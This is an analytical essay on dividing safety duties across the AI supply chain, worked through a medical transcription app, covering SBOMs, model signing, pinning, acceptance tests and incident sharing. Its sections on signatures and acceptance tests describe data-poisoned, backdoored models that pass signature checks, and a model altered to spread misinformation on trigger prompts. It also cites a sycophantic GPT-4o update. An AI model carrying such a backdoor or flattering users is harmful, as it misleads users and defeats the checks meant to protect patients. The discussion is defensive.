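Cloud companies call the way they divide security work with customers "shared responsibility". In Amazon's version, the company secures the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and programs. Despite the name, most tasks belong to only one side. Amazon is responsible for keeping intruders out of the data centre, for example, while the medical app's developer is responsible for keeping its passwords out of public files.

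This works fairly well for security because both sides usually know which part is theirs. It is less useful for the quality of a model's answers. When old serving software on Microsoft's Azure ignored customers' reasoning-effort settings in 2025, Microsoft was clearly responsible for maintaining that software. But a customer who knows who maintains the software still doesn't know how closely the host's answers must match the original model's, or who has to compare them.

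The EU rules don't fill this gap either. A host that only serves another company's model probably isn't the model's provider, and it isn't the app's provider. For a high-risk system, the host would have to sign a written agreement, but the app's developer would have to ask for the right promises in it. Hosts therefore have fewer clear duties than their influence on the final answers would suggest.

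### Should each duty follow the role?

The software industry generally wants laws to match each company's duties to its role. BSA, a trade body for software companies, makes this case in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It distinguishes developers, who create models or systems; integrators, who build models into applications; and deployers, who use them. Like Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, BSA says each of these groups knows only part of what matters. It adds that deployers often deal directly with consumers.

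BSA argues that each company should have duties it can carry out with the information it has. This would protect consumers better because the company best placed to find a risk would have to deal with it. BSA points to privacy law, which distinguishes a company that decides why to process personal data from one that processes the data on that company's instructions.

Much of this division of duties is right. For example, it would be pointless to make the base model's developer check whether a particular hospital still keeps a separate allergy list.

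BSA's approach largely takes each company's knowledge as given, but companies can partly choose what they know. A model developer that never asks how hospitals use its model will know less and could therefore have fewer duties. A law can instead require companies to collect information and pass it on, as Articles 25 and 53 do. Privacy law is also an imperfect precedent, because a payroll company can follow an employer's instructions for handling staff records, whereas a base model's developer has already made thousands of decisions that the app's developer can't see or reverse.

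BSA's list of what deployers are best placed to do is also long, and includes understanding how people use the system, providing human oversight, reviewing outputs, receiving complaints and assessing real-world conditions that may affect performance. A large hospital group could manage this, but a clinic with three doctors would probably sign the contract without being able to do it all. If the supplier's terms then cap its liability and make the clinic responsible for checking every output, the clinic bears most of the risk and has little power to reduce it. The same can happen to a small app developer that depends on a large model company.

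This doesn't always mean duties should move upstream. The app's developer may be small but still be the only company that can add an allergy field. A better rule would give the developer the duty to add one and require its suppliers to provide what it needs, including notice of changes. A supplier's liability could then depend partly on whether it had met that requirement.

BSA's three roles also leave no one responsible for some faults. The Kimi fault arose from the interaction between a model's template and a serving program, and it could have occurred even if each team had met every duty of its role. The hosting provider, the data supplier and the evaluation contractor don't fit neatly into any of the three roles.

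The table shows how these laws and contracts divide the duties for the medical app, assuming that the app is a high-risk medical device, first sold in the EU after August 2028 under the AI Act as it now stands, and that the companies use standard contracts with no special clauses.

| Duty | Who holds it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the base model's capabilities and limits to the app's developer | Base model's developer | Article 53 |
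| Assess and document the finished app before sale | App's developer | Provider's duty |
| Check the quality of the hospitals' transcripts before training | App's developer | Provider's duty, even if the hospital also checks |
| Assign competent staff to oversee use | Hospital | Deployer's duty |
| Explain which visits the evaluation covered | Evaluation contractor | Written agreement under Article 25, if the developer asks for this |
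| Warn of a model update before it takes effect | Nobody clearly | Documentation must be current, but no rule sets a notice period |
| Warn of changes to serving software or chips | Nobody clearly | Depends on what the host agrees to |
| Test the app again after an upstream change | App's developer | Provider's duty, but the developer may not know about the change |
| Test how different companies' system prompts work together | Nobody clearly | The app's developer may never see the other prompts |
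| Tell the app's developer that the hospital has dropped its separate allergy list | Nobody clearly | The hospital must report risks it notices, but may not see this as one |
| Warn other hospitals about a minor error that one of them reported | Nobody clearly | The duties to warn are clearest for serious incidents and breaches of the rules |
| Trace a fault from the hospital back to the base model | Nobody clearly | Each company can investigate only its own part |
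| Compensate a patient injured by a defect | App's developer, jointly with the base model's developer if the model was defective | Product Liability Directive |

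## Records and checks that cross organizational lines

No law clearly requires a hosting provider to warn the medical app's developer about new serving software, or requires anyone to trace a missing allergy back to its source. Companies can still do both if they keep records that others can read and run tests whose results others can use. Many of the tools for this come from ordinary software security. They are good at showing which file a company received and where it came from, but much worse at showing how a model will behave.

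### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program, the parts inside those parts, and so on. Two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are in wide use. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners updated their advice on these lists in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file).

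When someone reports a weakness in a component, a company that keeps lists of the components in its products can search them instead of asking every team what it uses. After the March attack on LiteLLM, a search would have found products that contained the altered versions. It might not have helped FutureSearch, which got LiteLLM through a code editor plugin, because a product's list needn't include the tools engineers used to write it. CISA says the lists make the response to a new weakness significantly faster, but gives no measurements.

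Under the new advice, authors should also say whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. This would help the medical app's developer tell whether there is somebody to ask or whether the information lies beyond the supplier's own accountability horizon.

AI products need more than this. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for a list of an AI system's components, in seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A model's entry should include its known limitations and the model it descends from, and a dataset's entry should describe where the data came from and how people labelled it. The working group warns that a list is not enough to secure a supply chain.

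Under the guidance, an AI list's author marks the model's hash as unknown if they can't access the model file. A developer that reaches the base model only over a network would therefore have no hash for the one component that can change without the developer's knowledge. The list also wouldn't have prevented the Kimi fault, because it could have named the model and the version of vLLM but not shown that vLLM dropped an option the model needed.

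CISA wants a new list for every new version. It admits that cloud software changes so often that sending a list each time could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient.

### How complete the documentation is

A component list can only be as good as the documentation behind it. On Hugging Face, much of that documentation is in model cards, where developers describe a model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a public tool to build a component list for each of the 97,940 models on the site with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each list out of 100 by counting the fields it was able to fill.

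| Category | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Information about the list and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Name, version, licence and similar basics | 20 | 82% |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 20% |
| Links to code, data and papers | 10 | 68% |

The average total was 54.3, after small deductions for missing fields. That figure overstates how complete the documentation was, because the first two categories hardly varied and gave almost every model 28 points before deductions. The lowest total was 46.6, only about 8 points below the average, and the average model's category for limits and risks was mostly empty. About 39% of the lists named at least one dataset. Only 211 of the 97,940 had a description with real content instead of a placeholder.

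Some fields are probably blank because the tool couldn't fill them. Two were empty in every list, which looks more like a limitation of the tool than 97,940 separate omissions. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true, so the description of the UCI heart disease dataset would have counted as complete despite its long-standing error.

Applications disclose even less about their data. Of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues collected, only 308, or 8%, directly mentioned a dataset.

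Documentation helps with known faults if someone else reads it. In the allergy case, the base model's developer had documented the model's tendency to drop items from long lists, but nobody at the app's developer opened the page. Neither study measured whether better-documented models fail less often in products.

### What a signature proves

*Sentry* (2025) explains that software signs a model by computing a hash of the file's contents and signing that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hash from their own copy and compare it with the signed hash. If a single weight has changed since signing, the hashes will differ.

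The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder, so an altered tokenizer would fail the check just as altered weights would. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but the signature helps only hosts that check it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing that check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

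*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA, a widely used framework that specifies a record of who built a piece of software, with what instructions and settings, and from which components. A customer that required a record from LiteLLM's own build system would have refused the March versions, which didn't come from that system. The customer would probably have accepted the October version, which did come from it, unless they noticed the wrong repository name in the record.

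Neither tool covers the whole route to the customer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical, so they don't show which registry a customer's copy came from.

### A signed model with poisoned data

Suppose the base model's developer collects 260 billion tokens of text from the web, and 250 of the documents are poisoned, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The developer doesn't notice and trains the model. It then hashes the finished weights, signs the hash and publishes everything, along with a build record and a component list.

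The records for the medical app's model are all accurate, but the model still has a backdoor. The app's developer downloads the weights, recomputes the hash and finds that it matches. The signature belongs to the right company. The build record names the right training code and gives the correct hash of the training data, and the component list describes that data accurately. These records are accurate because the model was trained on exactly the collection they identify, which contains the 250 poisoned documents.

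None of the checks has failed. The signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the poisoning happened before the signing. Repeating the training exactly wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since the same data would produce it again.

Once somebody finds the poisoned documents, every developer with a hash of its training data can check whether it used that collection, and every application operator can search its lists for the affected models. Without these records, a warning might never reach the hospitals.

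Honest faults pass the same way. OpenAI could have signed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the signature would have been perfectly valid.

### Compressed copies of signed models

A signature also covers only the version of the file that was signed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each fine-tuning or compression of a model needs a new hash and a new signature. The company that compresses a model is often not the one that trained it, and its signature on the compressed file doesn't prove that it compressed the original faithfully.

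A customer could check by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. This is possible with ordinary software, where over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when rebuilt. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) searched 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face for the information needed to do this. Nineteen model cards named the version of the compression software, but none of the repositories had a full record of how that software had been built, so by their measure an outsider could not verify any of them from the records.

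That zero is partly a result of the file format, which has no field for these settings. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Only one matched when they used the information on the model cards. They then supplied two missing facts, the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls rounding, and seven files matched on one common family of chips and five on another.

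The rounding setting determines whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. With three significant digits, $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$ gives 0.01 if the chip rounds the product first and 0.0088 if it doesn't. Such differences can change the stored weights without anyone tampering with them. In the one model tested for quality, choosing the setting that makes different chips give matching results raised perplexity by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

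All four repositories came from one publisher, so the result may not hold widely, but it suggests that the missing records are short and easy to provide. Customers could use them to detect a compressed model that had been altered, but not one compressed faithfully from a poisoned original.

### Pinned versions and notice of changes

Pinning means specifying an exact version of a component instead of taking the latest. It protects customers from faults in updates they haven't chosen. The best evidence comes from software packages, where pinning kept many LiteLLM users safe in March.

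For models, pinning means using a snapshot instead of an alias, but that did not protect against Anthropic's faults of August 2025, which were outside the weights. Pinning also keeps old faults in place, so the app's developer would miss a fix for a dangerous behavior.

A pinned version eventually expires, so the app's developer needs enough notice to replace it. Suppose the developer needs three weeks to test a replacement model, four weeks to fine-tune it, and eight weeks to get the hospitals' approval. That comes to 105 days, 11 more than the notice OpenAI gave for two chat models in 2026. Keeping the old model running longer would cost the supplier money, because fewer and fewer customers would be using it.

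A useful notice would state what changed, when the change takes effect and how long the old version will remain available. But the supplier can describe only the changes it thinks matter. The speech-to-text supplier in the sepsis example would probably have announced better overall accuracy, since it didn't know about the misheard medical terms.

It is hard to say how much pinning helps with models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends it, along with plans for returning to older models, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't compare companies that do this with companies that don't.

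### Acceptance tests

An application operator that holds back a new version can use an acceptance test to decide whether to accept it. The test runs a fixed set of cases through the finished product and compares the results with what the operator needs. Unlike the checks on files, it can catch faults in how components work together, regardless of who made the components.

The choice of cases matters more than the number. Suppose a new version omits 1% of allergies. If the developer tests about 300 visits in which a patient mentions an allergy, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission. If it picks visits at random and patients mention an allergy in only 5% of them, it needs about 6,000 visits for the same chance. Complaints from doctors are therefore a good source of test cases.

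Acceptance tests miss whatever nobody thought to include, and they are particularly weak against deliberate backdoors. In 2023, researchers altered a popular open model to spread misinformation in response to specific prompts and uploaded it to a public site. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the altered model passed normal tests. Developers also need to know when to run the tests. If a host changes its software without notice, the app's developer has to test on a schedule or watch for signs of a change, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

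Some evidence suggests that tests help more when several companies can see them. Microsoft repaired its Azure service soon after a public comparison of hosts, and Moonshot's public test helped an outside engineer find the Kimi faults on vLLM. Both are successes that somebody chose to write about, so they don't show how often such tests work. But in both cases the problem persisted until somebody compared one company's results with another's.

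A hospital could also give its difficult cases to the base model's developer, which could run them before releasing an update and see negative flips that its own tests don't cover. Patients' privacy is an obstacle, though invented visits might replace some of the real cases. The developer might also train its model on the cases, deliberately or not, and score well on them without improving elsewhere, so the hospital should keep some of them to itself.

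### Gradual release and tests in production

Some faults appear only when real people use a product. In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. In their study of the six roles, Hopkins and colleagues mention CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update grounded travellers in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

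A missing allergy may be harder to notice than a crash. Suppose the medical app writes 50,000 summaries a day and a new version leaves an allergy out of one in 500. If doctors notice and report one omission in 20, they will report about five of the 100 omissions each day.

| | Everyone gets the new version | 1% of summaries use it |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per day | 100 | 1 |
| Average omissions up to the first report | 20 | 20 |
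| Average time to the first report | A few hours | 20 days |
| Further omissions if the repair takes three days | 300 | 3 |

The gradual release prevents harm while the developer investigates the first complaint, but it doesn't reduce the harm that occurs before then. It also makes the first complaint arrive much later. If the developer expands the release after a week without complaints, it has about a 70% chance of giving everyone the faulty version.

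The app's developer could shorten the wait by having someone compare a sample of the new summaries with their recordings. It could also send invented visits with known answers through the live service every day. These tests would catch a fault caused by an unannounced change at the host, as long as the fault affected visits like the invented ones.

Gradual releases by different companies can interfere. If the base model's developer, the host and the app's developer each try a change on a random 10% of requests, only one request in 1,000 gets all three changes. A fault that needs all three will be very rare until the companies expand their releases, and then it will suddenly be common. Anthropic had a small version of this problem internally when an unrelated experiment in Claude Code hid a fault from its testers. Companies could avoid some of these problems by sharing their release dates,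 which is much easier than sharing their code.

### Sharing incident reports

Once a fault has reached users, a report from one customer can protect the others. In software security, suppliers publish advisories in a standard format to tell customers which versions are vulnerable and whether a fix is coming. Customers' tools then compare the advisories with lists of the components each customer uses.

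Models have no real equivalent of software advisories. Ma and colleagues found no standard public resource for the risks of models and datasets, and Natanzi and Tang list incident response among the open problems for systems built on language models. Model faults are hard to record partly because a software advisory can identify a faulty line of code, whereas a fault such as "drops allergies from long visits" might occur with one prompt and not another.

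The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm. Sean McGregor described it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), citing aviation's accident databases as a model. The database depends heavily on press coverage, so it is more likely to include a dramatic failure than a string of small omissions at three hospitals.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures, since a report may help competitors, attract lawsuits and make an honest supplier look worse than a secretive one. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Reports without identifying details suit lessons that apply to everybody, but they wouldn't be enough for the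 medical app, because another hospital needs to know which product and version left out the allergy.

The security tests of 2026 offer the most direct evidence that disclosure helps. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Irregular then told its other customers. But all of these companies used the same contractor, so it was clear whom to warn. An app developer that finds a fault in a model usually doesn't know who else uses it.

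### Four responses to harm

Records and tests are mostly ways to avoid harm or limit it. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it and tries to restore the injured party's earlier position, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. They say a response has to be achievable, and the people whose cooperation it requires have to agree to it or have no choice.

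In one example, a speech-to-text update made a sepsis model less accurate for some patients. For recourse, the firm behind the sepsis model could stop using dictated notes or ask to return to the old speech-to-text version. Repair would mean correcting the speech-to-text model or making the sepsis model handle transcription errors. Reparation could be a discount for the hospitals or damages for the patients. Prevention could be tests or disclosures for later updates.

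They then imagine the same failure in three kinds of market. In the first, one vertically integrated firm owns the whole chain and competes with others like it. In the second, a horizontally integrated firm owns all the models, while the health-record platform and the hospitals stay independent. The third is a free market of many small firms.

| | One firm owns the chain | One firm owns the models | Many small firms |
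|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Hard, because hospitals can't reject one feature and switching is expensive | Hospitals may have to give up a whole bundle of models | Hospitals can switch, but the new sepsis model may use the same faulty transcripts |
| Repair | Technically easier, but the firm may neglect a local problem | The record platform can notice a harmful change and negotiate | Difficult if the firms don't know about one another |
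| Reparation | Unlikely, because the firm can blame the hospital | Limited competition gives the firm little reason to offer it | Fairly simple if everybody knows who was involved |
| Prevention | The firm can order tests and staged releases itself | Several organizations have to cooperate | Firms have good reasons to adopt common standards |

The platform in the second market doesn't control the models, but it sees both their outputs and what happens at the hospitals. If it had a reason to look, it could spot a change that neither side would recognize alone.

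Hopkins and colleagues judge the free market a little too favorably. They acknowledge that independent firms may not know of one another, but compensation is fairly simple in a free market only if the firms involved are known and somebody can explain what went wrong. Their analysis is also a thought experiment, with no data on how often hospitals obtain any of the four responses.

The records described above can make these responses easier. An old version that is still available makes recourse possible, and a component list helps a patient's lawyer find the speech-to-text supplier, but neither ensures that the supplier will agree to pay.

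### Putting the chain under one company

If divided knowledge causes these failures, one company might avoid them by buying or building every part. Its managers could order teams to share their records, its engineers could read all the code, and nobody would have to negotiate a notice period. It would also bear more of the harm from its own mistakes, which would weaken the free riding that Varian described.

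Teams with the same owner can still fail to share information. OpenAI owned the research on emotional reliance, the launch process and the product when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anthropic had both the user complaints and the list of routing changes in August 2025 but didn't connect them at first. A shared owner can repair such faults faster, but somebody still has to notice them. Shared ownership also leaves the hospitals without an outside supplier that has a reason to disagree. When one company makes the model, the app and the tests, its teams may all accept the same mistaken assumption.

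Concentration also changes how many people one fault reaches. Suppose ten suppliers each serve 10 of 100 hospitals, and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault in a year. On average, 10 hospitals are affected per year, and the chance of at least one fault is 65%. If a single company with the same 10% chance serves all 100, the average is still 10, but in any given year either all the hospitals are affected or none are.

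If better coordination halves that company's risk to 5%, the average number of hospitals affected each year falls to 5, but there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 have the problem together. When 10 hospitals have to stop using the app, the others can lend staff or take patients, but none can do so when all 100 have to stop.

In defense of integration, the ten suppliers probably build on the same few base models, so their faults aren't independent, and a fault that affects everyone is likely to be found sooner. These points make the difference smaller than the example suggests. But merging the ten app developers would do nothing about a fault in the base model they already share. Integration is most convincing for parts that interact closely and that outsiders can't test separately, such as a model and its serving software.

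### Giving one party the duty to test

A less drastic remedy is to keep the companies separate but make one of them responsible for testing the finished product. This addresses the most common excuse in the examples so far, that each party thought another was checking. For the medical app, the natural choice is the app's developer, which can assemble the whole product and stop its release.

The other parties may then do less. Suppose the suppliers' own tests catch 80% of faults and the app developer's test independently catches 90% of the rest, so 2% get through. If the suppliers stop testing because the duty belongs to somebody else, 10% get through, five times as many. To get back to 2%, the app developer's test would have to catch 98% of faults.

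The duty can also be impossible to carry out. The app's developer can't test a change it hasn't heard about, compare a new version with an old one that no longer exists, or repair weights it can't access. A small firm might respond by running a token test and filing the report. So suppliers need matching duties to keep testing their own parts, give notice of changes, keep the old version available long enough for comparison, and act on faults the developer reports. The hospital would have to supply difficult cases and say when its working practices change.

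This arrangement seems better than integration for most AI products because it keeps suppliers that can disagree with one another while making someone responsible for checking the whole product. It won't find a backdoor that nobody knows how to trigger, and no good comparison yet exists of products with and without such a duty. But in the allergy case, it would have given one company a clear reason to test a long visit before a patient had one.
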